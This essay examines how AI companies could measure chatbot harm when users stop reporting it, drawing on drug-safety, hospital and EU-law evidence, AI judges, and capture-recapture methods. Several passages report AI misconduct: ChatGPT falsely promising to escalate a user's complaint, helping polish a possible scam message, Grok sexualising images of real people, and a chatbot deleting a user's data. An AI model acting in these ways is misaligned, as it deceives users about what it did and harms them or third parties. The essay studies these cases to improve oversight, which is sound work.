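Many players may not have seen the thank-you messages. In an undated post, *Player Behavior in Overwatch*, Blizzard said it had just fixed a fault that kept many players from receiving them. If the fault already existed in January, some of the people behind the 20% rise had never received a thank-you message.

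Kaplan's figures are still a useful example of reports and harm moving in opposite directions. If both percentages described the same behaviour, reports per incident would have risen by about 45% (1.20 divided by 0.83). They don't quite match, because the first covers all bad behaviour and the second only abusive chat, and the published accounts don't explain how Blizzard counted abusive chat. But a manager who measured harm by reports would have concluded that bad behaviour had risen by 20%.

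### Replies to doctors who report side effects

Medicine has better experiments. Drug regulators depend on doctors and nurses to report suspected side effects, known as adverse drug reactions, but only a small share are reported.

In *Understanding causes of incomplete reports of adverse drug reactions*, a study of an HIV drug in Uganda, a health worker described reporting several cases of lost libido and seeing no result: "After a while we quit reporting." Others kept reporting but left out details because they felt that nobody used the data. A lack of response may therefore reduce the quality of reports as well as their number.

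A trial in western Sweden tested whether a fuller reply would make doctors more likely to report drug reactions again. Every doctor who reported a reaction between January and March 2006 got either the usual feedback letter or the same letter with extra information about the drug, assigned at random by workplace. Over the rest of that period and the next six months, 39% of the 49 doctors who got the fuller letter reported more than once, compared with 22% of the 66 who got the usual one.

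That is a gap of 17 percentage points, larger than the six or seven points that Sjoberg and colleagues found after a repair on FixMyStreet. But only about 19 doctors reported again in one group and 14 or 15 in the other, and if two of the 19 had not done so, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant.

Every doctor in the trial got a reply, so the result does not show what happens when a regulator starts replying to reports. It does suggest that the content of a reply matters. The doctors who got more information noticed it but did not rate their letters as better overall. The extra information may have worked because it was useful to doctors, who will probably prescribe the same drug again. Few chatbot users would find an explanation of OpenAI's content policy as useful.

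OpenAI could run a much larger version of this trial. It could randomly assign reporters to receive either a decision with reasons or only a receipt, then count how many in each group report again. With 10,000 people in each group, it could reliably detect a rise in repeat reporting from 12% to 13.5%. Anthropic and Google currently remove the link between feedback and the account that sent it, so they would first have to keep some form of that link.

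General publicity is a cheaper alternative to individual replies. Johansson, Hägg and Wallerstedt (2011), in *Impact of information letters on the reporting rate of adverse drug reactions*, randomly assigned 151 Swedish primary care units to receive either three one-page letters over a year or no letters. Each letter described a recent case and explained what to report. The units that got letters sent 79 reports, 20 of them from a single unit, and the others sent 52. This difference could easily be chance (P = 0.34).

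The trial was too small to rule out a real effect. Johansson and colleagues calculated that it had only a 17% chance of detecting a difference of the size they saw. Delivery was also poor, as only 29% of survey respondents in the chosen units remembered receiving a letter.

The letters may have improved what people reported. Units that received them sent 37 reports of the kind Swedish rules require, such as serious or unexpected reactions, compared with 15 from the other units. The units that received letters had also sent more of these reports the year before, 30 compared with 19, so the letters probably explain only part of the difference.

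More intensive campaigns can raise reporting sharply even when individual reporters get no reply. In *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting*, one medical centre received posters, lectures, online lessons and reminders, while two others did not. The estimated odds of reporting during the campaign were 74 times higher at the first centre, with a plausible range of 21 to 260. The effect then gradually faded. An AI company that advertised its report button might see a similar rise and decline, and would need to avoid reading either as a change in harm.

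A follow-up question can also work as a reply. A quarter of the Finnish health professionals who had reported a drug reaction were later asked for more information, according to *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*. Few minded, and some were pleased because it showed that somebody had noticed their report. In the same survey, 42% said that feedback would make them report more. The sample was small and they were only stating an intention, so the Swedish trial is better evidence that people do report more after feedback.

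### Feedback on hospital incidents

Hospitals ask staff to report incidents such as wrong doses, falls and near misses. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop* (Seferian, Berdahl and colleagues, 2025) describes feedback to these reporters as rare. Hospitals that have introduced it have usually changed several other things too, which makes its effect hard to isolate.

*Evaluation of an intervention aimed at improving voluntary incident reporting in hospitals* (2007) describes the largest controlled test, which compared ten hospital units in South Australia with ten similar ones. The first ten received intense training, new ways to report, changes in how managers handled reports, and better feedback. Wards in this group gained about 60 more reports per 10,000 occupied bed-days than the other wards (plausible range 24 to 97). Emergency departments gained about 40 per 10,000 visits.

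Easier reporting may explain much of this. Staff sent 1,005 reports on a new one-page form and 264 through a call centre, and anonymous reports increased. The researchers also did not assign units at random, so the two groups of units may have differed from the start.

In *Increasing Patient Safety Event Reporting Among Pediatric Residents*, Vijayan and Limon (2022) counted the reports that trainee doctors at a children's hospital in California sent each month as the hospital introduced changes one at a time.

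| Step added | Average reports a month | Change from previous step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | |
| Training | 5.8 | +5.2 |
| Support from hospital leaders | 8.8 | +3.0 |
| Personal feedback on each report | 12.3 | +3.5 |
| $10 prize for the best proposed solution | 16.6 | +4.3 |

In the feedback step, a senior doctor thanked each trainee and described what the hospital had done about the problem. Vijayan and Limon write that this produced the most significant increase in reporting, but in their own figures the increases after training and after the prize were both larger. They had no comparison group and found no statistically significant difference between the steps. Feedback also began in March 2020, when the pandemic was changing hospital work. The trainees may simply have got used to reporting over the 30 months.

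A stronger test may come from a trial of the SAFE Loop. In this programme, nurses choose one type of medication error to report for a few months, learn to write more informative reports and then hear what the hospital found and plans to change. After trying the idea on three units, Seferian and colleagues began a trial that randomly assigned 20 units to the programme or to usual care. The trial will test all parts of the programme together, so it won't show how much of any improvement comes from the feedback.

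### When many reports are a good sign

Patient-safety specialists often worry more about a hospital with few reports than about one with many. All large hospitals have incidents, so a very low count suggests staff are afraid to report them or think reporting is pointless. England's hospital regulator had placed the Royal United Hospital in Bath in the bottom quarter for reporting incidents, and a Health Foundation project report from the hospital treats this as a problem.

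Frequent reporting also gives a hospital more chances to learn before a patient gets hurt. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* that about 70% of the 5.9 million incidents English acute hospitals reported between 2003 and 2013 had caused no harm. A nurse who reports a wrong dose that a colleague caught in time may prevent a fatal one later.

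In *Trends in healthcare incident reporting and relationship to safety and quality data*, Hutchinson, Young and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals that reported more incidents scored better on safety culture in a staff survey and had better ratings for managing risk. Slips, trips and falls made up a smaller share of their reports, which suggests that their staff were also reporting kinds of incident that staff elsewhere left out.

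Neither study found that hospitals with more reports were safer for patients. Hutchinson and colleagues found no link between reporting and death rates, and Howell and colleagues found a correlation of just −0.01 in 2011. Patient satisfaction was not clearly related to reporting either. Howell and colleagues also say that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their tables show no significant link between claims and total reports, and hospitals with more claims per bed reported more harm.

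The comparison with the staff survey is more informative because the survey asked staff whether they had seen an incident in the past month. This gives a rough count that doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

| Staff survey question | Correlation with reporting rate |
|---|---|
| Hospital encourages reporting | 0.26 |
| Hospital informs staff about incidents | 0.23 |
| Staff hear about changes made after reports | 0.20 |
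| Hospital takes action to prevent further incidents | 0.13 (could be chance) |
| Staff saw an incident in the past month | 0.09 (could be chance) |
| Hospital punishes people involved in incidents | −0.18 |

Reporting was more closely related to how hospitals treated reporters than to how many incidents staff saw. It was at least as strongly related to hearing about changes as to believing that the hospital acts, although the two figures are too close to rank with confidence. All of these links are weak. A correlation of 0.20 means differences in feedback account for about 4% of the differences in how hospitals rank on reporting. Feedback may encourage reports, or hospitals that receive many reports may have more to tell their staff.

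Howell and colleagues conclude that regulators should not use reporting rates to judge how safe a hospital is. A high rate can mean either that staff trust the reporting system or that care is dangerous. The number of reports can also rise because the system is more widely used. English hospitals sent about 67,000 reports from 2003 to 2005, the scheme's first years, and over a million in 2013, mostly for this reason.

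A reporting rate can become less informative when managers treat a high rate as good. The California hospital set a goal of more than 13 trainee reports a month and showed the count to its board of trustees. Staff may send trivial reports to meet such a goal, and the count then no longer measures how much they trust the system.

AI companies should be especially cautious about claiming that many reports prove users trust them. Hospital staff have a professional duty to report and can recognise a near miss, whereas chatbot users have no such duty and won't see a dangerous answer that a filter blocked. If users had only become more willing to report, most of the extra reports would probably concern minor problems they used to ignore. A matching rise in reports of serious harm would be harder to attribute to that willingness alone.

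### Legal duties to answer

In the EU, some reporters have a legal right to an answer. Article 16 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to let anyone notify them of material the person considers illegal, as Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms* sets out. If the sender gives an electronic address, the service must confirm receipt and tell them its decision, both without undue delay. It must also explain how to challenge the decision, according to the law's text, as published by the law firm Hannes Snellman.

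These rules cover the first two kinds of answer, a receipt and a decision, but do not require the service to give the reporter its reasons, which are closer to what the Swedish trial tested. Another article requires services to have a contact point for users that does not rely only on automated tools, as the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán (2024) explains.

Article 16's duty to answer reports covers only illegal content, so it gives users no right to a decision when they report a chatbot response that is harmful but lawful. Much of what CCDH reported from its Dublin account may fall into this category.

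It is also unclear how far a chatbot counts as a hosting service. Shared conversations and custom GPTs fit the description fairly well, because users store them with OpenAI for others to open. A private answer fits less well, because the chatbot generates it and only the user can see it.

ChatGPT's new status under the law does not settle this. The Commission designated it as a very large search engine, not as a platform, and the extra duties concern matters such as assessing and reducing risks to minors and mental well-being (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain that these duties apply to the search function and that the status of ordinary chat remains open. They see a case for treating chat as a related system whose risks OpenAI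 must assess. Even if the Commission agrees, that duty would cover assessing risks, not replying to the people who report them.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is less specific about replies. It requires services to run a complaints procedure that is easy to use, including for children, and to take appropriate action on complaints, but the Act itself does not require them to tell every complainant the outcome. As Parliament passed it, the Act covered search services and services where users can see one another's content. ChatGPT's search and sharing features fit those categories, but a chatbot that only talked to one person at a time and did not search the web would not have been covered.

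The European Commission has treated poor reporting tools as a legal problem in themselves. It secured commitments from Meta to give EU users of Facebook and Instagram easily accessible ways to report illegal content and complain about moderation decisions, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*.

On 3 December 2026 the European Commission also reached a preliminary view that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements. Millions of these ads had generated billions of views in the EU, and Meta had not given people adequate tools to report them, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission wants users to be able to report large numbers of suspected scams easily. Meta can reply before any final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of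 its worldwide turnover.

### What answering costs

Personal answers take a lot of staff time. Suppose a company receives 100,000 reports a month and a reviewer needs six minutes to write each reply, on top of the time spent reviewing the report. Writing the replies would take 10,000 hours a month, or about 67 full-time employees. If the replies encourage people and reports rise by a fifth, the company would need 80. With only 67, it could answer just 83% of reports, and some of the people whom the replies encouraged would again get no reply.

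The additional reports may also be less useful. *Experiences from ten years of incident reporting in health care* describes managers in Swedish hospitals who wanted to spend less time reporting incidents and more time preventing them. In drug safety, Velo, Motola and colleagues (2007), in *Oral Presentations*, warn that excessive reporting may add noise that makes new side effects harder to detect, and Johansson and colleagues make the same point about reports of mild, well-known reactions. Large numbers of weak submissions can also overwhelm the staff who check them, as happened at curl.

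The law lets online platforms take measures against people who misuse the reporting system, according to Crowell & Moring's *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024). Explaining why a report failed would be a gentler way to reduce weak reports, and the Swedish letters are some evidence that people can learn what to send.

An automatic receipt is easy to send, but it may do harm if nothing follows, as some social media users whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed found. People who hear nothing can suppose that the report got lost, but those who have read "we will review this" have more reason to think that the company looked and did not care. The interviews make this plausible but can't show whether a receipt with no follow-up discourages people more than no receipt.

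An AI company could cheaply use its own models to write replies that sound personal, but these could mislead reporters, as ChatGPT did when it falsely promised to escalate Allan Brooks's complaint. A polite, detailed message would restore trust only if the company had reviewed the report. A short question about something in the report would be more convincing, provided somebody read the answer.

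## Measuring harm without relying on volunteers

Better replies may bring some reporters back, but to tell whether they have, a company needs an independent measure of harm.

### Asking a random sample of users

A company can ask a random sample of its users whether a particular harm happened to them in the past week, and then ask those who say yes whether they reported it. The answers give the share of users affected and an estimate of how likely affected users are to report. Instagram asked the first question in its 2021 survey of bad experiences.

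Measuring rare harms requires large samples. If 1% of users encountered a certain harm in the past week, a survey of 10,000 people would put the share between about 0.8% and 1.2%, precise enough to reveal a doubling. But only about 100 respondents would have encountered the harm. If five of them had reported it, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, so the survey could easily miss a drop from 5% to 3%.

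People who are tired of sending reports may also ignore surveys. If a harm affects 2% of users and those users are half as likely to respond as everyone else, the survey estimate will be about 1%. The trend would still be right if that difference in response rates stayed the same, but fatigue could widen it.

A survey of the general population can reach people harmed by someone else's use of a chatbot, whom a survey of users would miss. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) suggests combining census data on age with survey data on scams to estimate how many people are exposed to fraud that uses AI-cloned voices. But victims rarely know which company's model a scammer used, so such an estimate would describe the whole industry.

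### AI judges on sampled conversations

An AI judge is a language model that reads a conversation and labels it according to written instructions. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI used such judges on past ChatGPT conversations. The judges looked for conversations in which the user's mood got worse, then considered whether ChatGPT had caused it. These conversations were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave.

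Someone who has stopped using the report button can still reveal a problem this way by sounding annoyed. But the method depends on users reacting badly. Suppose mood worsens in 10,000 of 100,000 conversations, and 4% of those contain a violation, compared with 2% of the rest. A search limited to those 10,000 conversations could find at most 400 violations and would miss the other 1,800. It would probably miss many people like those who emailed OpenAI's executives in March 2025 because they were delighted with what ChatGPT was telling them.

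To estimate how common harm is, a company has to sample conversations whether or not users reacted to them. The image-sharing site Pinterest has done something similar every day for over a year, according to *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026). Pinterest samples the items people viewed that day, choosing popular and risky-looking ones more often, and uses a language model to label each item. It then gives the over-sampled items less weight so that the result represents all views.

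When Pinterest chose risky-looking items more often for labeling, it found 6 to 11 times as many violations with the same number of labels. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, it can typically detect a week-to-week change in prevalence of 5% to 6.5%. Prevalence was only weakly correlated with confirmed user reports, so the reports would have been a poor substitute for measuring it.

Even a very accurate judge can give a misleading figure for a rare harm. The rate it measures is:

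measured rate = r × p + f × (1 − p)

Here p is the true prevalence, r is the share of harmful items that the judge catches, and f is the share of harmless items that it flags by mistake. If the company knows r and f, it can work backwards to the true prevalence:

p = (measured rate − f) / (r − f)

False alarms make a rare harm look more common than it is and its growth look slower. Suppose 0.1% of conversations are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 0.1% of harmless ones. The measured rate is 0.19%, almost twice the true rate, and about half of the flagged conversations are harmless. If the true rate then doubles to 0.2%, the measured rate rises to only 0.28%, an increase of 47%.

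To estimate r and f, a company needs conversations labelled by both people and the judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) sets out this method and notes that evaluations typically give the judge's raw figure without a range of uncertainty. The correction can be large. In *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026), a model flagged signs of mental ill health in 29.4% of 2,977 UK police incident logs. Using human review to correct for the model's errors lowered the estimate to 22.9%, with a plausible range of 19.4% to 26.7%.

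No formula can correct the failure rate measured by a judge that catches nothing, because scaling up zero still gives zero. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied the automatic quality check on a food-ordering chatbot. In one batch of 100 test conversations, this judge reported no failures, while human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

The ordering chatbot's judge had often detected problems that fit none of its scoring categories. In a larger set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about faults in the shopping cart or in how the chatbot confirmed orders. It scored 113 of them under "brand voice", because its only other categories were understanding the customer's intent and personalisation. These scores did not affect the final pass or fail result. This was one small company's product, but any AI company that gives its judge a fixed list of harms could make the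 same mistake when a new kind of harm appears.

### An outside count of sexualised images

Outsiders can measure prevalence when conversations are public. On the social network X, people can ask Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit a photo in a public reply. For *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected about two million public Grok conversations in February and March 2026. They approximated a random sample by checking Grok's latest replies at random times of day.

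Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of the conversations, and the researchers could still retrieve the images for 50,041. An AI judge flagged 2,643 of these as conversations in which Grok had carried out a request to sexualise a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, or about 3% of the conversations with retrievable images. Without the human review, the estimate would have been 5.3%.

The true figure could still be higher. People checked all the flagged conversations but only 100 of the unflagged ones. If the judge had missed cases in 1% of the 47,398 unflagged conversations, the total would be about 2,000. The 1,436 conversations with missing images could also include some of the worst cases, since users or X may have deleted the images.

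User reports would be a poor guide to this harm because the people who made the requests got what they asked for, and all but 57 of the confirmed requests referred to the person in the picture as somebody else. Fontana and colleagues found that 170 people who made repeated requests accounted for 56% of cases, so banning a few users could reduce the harm considerably without changing how Grok responds to everyone else.

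### Reports per incident

A company with an independent measure of harm can divide the number of reports by that measure, as researchers divided emergency calls by detected gunshots. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a month, and the prevalence of one harm rises from 0.05% to 0.075% while reports of it fall from 1,000 to 900.

| | January | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated incidents | 50,000 | 75,000 | +50% |
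| Reports | 1,000 | 900 | −10% |
| Reports per 100 incidents | 2.0 | 1.2 | −40% |

The last row shows that users are reporting a much smaller share of the harm, which the company would have missed if it had looked only at the modest fall in reports. Both counts must cover the same harm, the same users and the same month. The company should also remove repeated and unfounded reports before comparing the counts.

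A new judge can create a false trend. If the old one caught 60% of incidents and its replacement catches 90%, the estimated number of incidents rises by half, and reports per incident appear to fall by a third. Sheahan reports that OpenAI's more capable judges found more of the real problems in a test set, so a false trend is likely whenever a company upgrades its judge. The company can avoid the error by running both judges on the same month's sample and adjusting the earlier figures.

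The ratio also falls if users notice less of the harm. To distinguish this from fatigue, a company could show paid participants a set of answers, some of them harmful, and ask them to identify any problems. If participants spot as many problems as they did a year earlier but reports per incident have fallen, users have probably become less willing to report.

### Estimating what both channels missed

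Capture-recapture estimates a total from the overlap between two incomplete lists. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains how biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, tag and release them, then catch a second group. The share of tagged animals in the second group is roughly the share of the whole population that they tagged.

A company could use user reports as one list and classifier flags as the other. Suppose it has 2,000 reports and 5,000 flags, and 100 incidents appear in both. Users therefore reported 100 of the 5,000 flagged incidents, or 2%. If they reported unflagged incidents at the same rate, the 2,000 reports are 2% of the total:

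2,000 × 5,000 / 100 = 100,000 incidents

The two lists contain 6,900 different incidents, so both channels missed the other 93,100. The estimated total of 100,000 is imprecise because it depends on only 100 matches, and chance alone could put it anywhere from about 84,000 to 124,000.

In principle, reporting fatigue doesn't have to change the estimate. If users become half as likely to report incidents, whatever the kind, reports fall to 1,000 and matches to 50, and the estimate is still 100,000.

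Multiple-systems estimation works only under certain assumptions, which *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023) lists. The set of incidents must not change during the count, the company must match records correctly, and every incident must have the same chance of entering a given list. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, because users and classifiers are both more likely to catch severe harm.

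The next table divides 100,000 invented incidents by severity. The totals are still 2,000 reports and 5,000 flags, but both channels are more likely to catch severe incidents.

| | Severe | Mild | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of incidents | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |
| Users report | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| The classifier flags | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| In both lists | 400 | 11 | 411 |
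| Capture-recapture estimate | 10,000 | about 90,000 | about 24,300 |

The overall estimate is less than a quarter of the true number because the severe cases create a large overlap that makes the lists look more complete than they are. Medical researchers have the same problem when death certificates and hospital records both tend to include the more serious cancers, an example given in *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020). *On the estimation of population size* (2017) notes that this kind of overlap often leads to underestimates in public health.

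Fatigue can make the error worse. If users stop reporting half of the mild incidents but keep reporting severe ones, the estimate drops from about 24,300 to 18,500, although the amount of harm has not changed.

Estimating severe and mild incidents separately solves the problem in this example. In practice, incidents within each group would still differ in ways that affect both lists. Some might also have no chance of being reported, such as when a chatbot successfully helps someone run a scam.

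Mistakes in the lists also distort the estimate. If half of the classifier's 5,000 flags are false alarms, the original estimate should be 50,000. If staff instead fail to match 20 of the 100 incidents that appear on both lists, perhaps because the company has detached reports from accounts, the original estimate rises to 125,000.

None of these errors is visible in the result. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested a version of capture-recapture on incomplete logs of AI agents' actions. When the logs tended to miss the same actions, or when records were hard to match, the estimate could be badly wrong without any warning. A company should therefore use capture-recapture as a rough check on a random-sample estimate, not as a replacement for it.

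### Learning from duplicate reports

Another option is to estimate reporting rates from duplicate reports, as Liu and colleagues did. Their New York data were complaints about street trees made to 311, the city's non-emergency service. They needed the time of every report, a record of which reports concerned the same problem, and the time the city inspected it.

The researchers stopped counting duplicate reports once an inspection took place or a fixed period had passed. They also removed repeat reports by the same caller, because these came from only one witness. The table shows their estimates of how long a new problem would wait for its first report.

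| Problem | Manhattan | Queens |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous tree in poor condition | 2.2 days | 4.3 days |
| Illegal damage to a tree in poor condition | 15.9 days | 30.7 days |
| Root, sewer or pavement problem | 111 days | 221 days |

A city could repeat this calculation each year to look for fatigue. If duplicate reports of similar trees arrived more slowly than in earlier years, residents would be reporting less readily, regardless of how many trees had fallen.

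The method doesn't work for private chats because each has only one witness. A user who reports every harmful answer and one who reports one in a thousand both produce no duplicate reports, so the data can't distinguish them. Liu and colleagues themselves warn that the method does not easily handle private problems, such as bed bugs in a flat.

The method could work for things that several people encounter independently, such as a shared conversation, a published GPT or a sexualised image in a public Grok thread. The researchers also suggest using it for software bugs. An AI company could try it on jailbreaks, but testers who share tips online would not be finding them independently, and the reporting rate would rise if more testers started looking.

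### Planting test reports

A planted report is a test case that an investigator sends through the ordinary reporting system to measure the response rate and waiting time. The investigator needs material that clearly breaks the rules, accounts to report it from, and a deadline. The test shows what real reporters are likely to experience, but it can't measure how much harm there is or how willing people are to report it.

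For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as non-consensual nudity and half as copyright infringement. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright infringement within 25 hours, but none of the others within three weeks. Both groups contained the same kind of image, so the reporting route probably explains the difference.

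Twenty-five reports are too few to prove that X never acted on complaints about nudity. If X removed 11% of images reported for nudity, 25 reports in a row would still fail about one time in 20. But the difference from the copyright reports is far too large to be due to chance.

Planting reports raises ethical problems because it can put harmful material online and take up reviewers' time. Li and colleagues used images of invented people and tried to limit how many users saw them. An AI company testing its own system could avoid publishing anything by placing prepared conversations directly in the review queue. The company would have to disguise them well, because reviewers who recognized them might treat them more carefully than real reports.

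AI companies can't plant incidents as freely as the phishing researchers did to measure whether users report harm. The researchers could send employees fake emails because the links were harmless, but giving chatbot users dangerous medical advice to see who reports it would put those users at risk.

Repeated tests can show that platforms are handling reports less well before people stop reporting. Under an EU code of conduct on hate speech, outside organisations report posts to social platforms and record the response. Platforms reviewed 90.4% of these reports within 24 hours in 2020, 81% in 2021 and 64.4% in 2022, according to EUbusiness' *Fight against online hate speech in Europe falters* (2022). The European Commission's factsheet for the 2022 round, *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, says the method was the same as in earlier rounds, which makes the decline more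 convincing.

The first monitoring round under a revised code used 3,356 reports from 41 organisations. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of the reports within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*. Because the code had changed, these results may not be comparable with those from earlier rounds.

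Outside testers can also make mistakes. In the same round, a significant share of reports were disputed or erroneous, partly because monitors had misused the reporting channels, according to Digital Watch's *EU monitoring highlights platform performance under revised hate speech code*. A low removal rate could therefore reflect poor reports as well as a poor response from the platform. The number of replies is a safer measure, since a platform can answer a report it rejects. When two fact-checking groups reported more than 300 videos for climate misinformation, YouTube never answered, according to Science Feedback's *YouTube and TikTok rarely act on climate misinformation*.

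### What only users can tell a company

An experiment in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) suggests that AI judges can't find every problem in a conversation, so companies may still need user reports.

The researchers took 1,000 cases from real conversations in which a user had objected to a chatbot's answer. They asked two models, one large and one small, to improve each answer, first without seeing the objection and then with it. Another model judged whether each new answer fixed what the user had complained about.

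| Model | Fixed without the user's feedback | Fixed with it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 70% | 89% |
| Small | 26% | 53% |

They then asked an AI judge to compare answers in cases where only the one written with feedback had fixed the problem. It chose the corrected answer in 34% of cases for the large model and 54% for the small one. The judge seemed to favour stylistic improvements over substantive corrections.

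The exact percentages are uncertain because people agreed only weakly with the model that judged whether a real user's problem had been fixed. Agreement was much better in a separate test where the researchers inserted the errors themselves. In that test too, the judge chose the large model's corrected answer in only 55% of cases. The complaints were mostly about answer quality, so judges may do better or worse with safety problems.

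The same experiment offers some support for keeping simple rating buttons, and more for collecting written reports. With the inserted errors, telling a model only that its answer was wrong, as a thumbs-down does, raised the share of problems it fixed by 3 to 10 percentage points. A full explanation raised it by 9 to 32 points.

Users also know what happened after the chat. In one case that Sheahan describes, a user made an ambiguous request to delete selected data from a spreadsheet, and ChatGPT wrote a small program that removed entire rows. OpenAI's judge detected the mistake because the user came back and said all their data was gone. If the user had left without reporting the loss, the conversation would have looked like a success.

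Harm to third parties can be just as hard to see. In another case, ChatGPT polished a message that asked someone for a gift card and may have been part of a romance scam. The judge examined the conversation only because it misclassified the pleas in the message as the user's own distress. Sheahan calls this a fortunate catch. The recipient could have said much more about the harm if they had known ChatGPT was involved.

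Reports can also alert a company to harms it has not thought to look for, as users' emails alerted OpenAI to delusional conversations. A judge with the right instructions could have counted such conversations, but only after somebody realised they were a problem.

### Privacy and the conversations a judge cannot read

Most people do not expect a stranger, or even a program, to study their private conversations. OpenAI's judges read only conversations that users' settings allowed the company to use to improve its models. This respects users' choices, but the sample no longer represents all users.

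People who opt out of having their conversations read may have more sensitive things to discuss. Suppose 30% of users opt out and harm is twice as common in their conversations. If 1% of the conversations a judge can read are harmful, the true figure for all users is 1.3%. A company whose safety classifiers already run on both groups could roughly estimate the gap by comparing how often they flag each group, without anyone reading the conversations.

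Pinterest also limits the intrusion by giving its judge the content without the users' identities, restricting access to the results, and deleting them after a time. It uses the labels only to measure prevalence, never to punish anyone. A chatbot company might struggle to limit itself to measurement if a sampled conversation showed that someone was about to hurt themselves or another person.

A company that uses an AI judge still needs human readers to estimate the judge's errors. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, readers would have to check about 10,000 harmless conversations to find ten such mistakes. Checking fewer conversations protects privacy but makes the company's estimate of prevalence less certain.

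User reports have an advantage here because the reporter chooses to share the conversation. Companies could make that choice easier by letting people select which messages to send.

### Figures to publish together

Companies could publish a small set of figures for each major type of harm.

| Figure | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Number of reports and of separate reporters | What people complain about, and whether a few of them send most of the reports |
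| Prevalence in a random sample, with the judge's error rates | Whether harm in conversations is rising or falling |
| Reports per 100 estimated incidents | Whether users are reporting a smaller share of the harm |
| Response rate and typical wait, checked with planted reports | Whether reporters have good reason to give up |
| Share of reporters who report again, with and without an answer | Whether people who hear nothing are more likely to stop |
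| Share of surveyed users who were harmed, and share of those who reported it | How much harm leaves no trace in a transcript, and how many victims stay silent |

If reports and the prevalence of harm both fall by 20% while reports per incident hold steady, the product has probably become safer. If reports fall by 20% but prevalence is unchanged, and the company is replying more slowly and fewer people are reporting again, fatigue is a more likely explanation. The figures on repeat reporting would not prove fatigue on their own, because people who get a reply may differ from those who don't.

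Existing disclosure proposals would capture only part of the harm. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to include these requests in their transparency reports. That would help outsiders see how quickly platforms respond, but it would not show how many victims never make a request.

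Companies may not want to reveal how common a harm is. Dobi and colleagues withhold Pinterest's prevalence figures for sensitive policies and instead illustrate a trend with an index that starts at 100. An AI company could publish a similar index, but it would need to mark every change to its judge, its rules or its report button.
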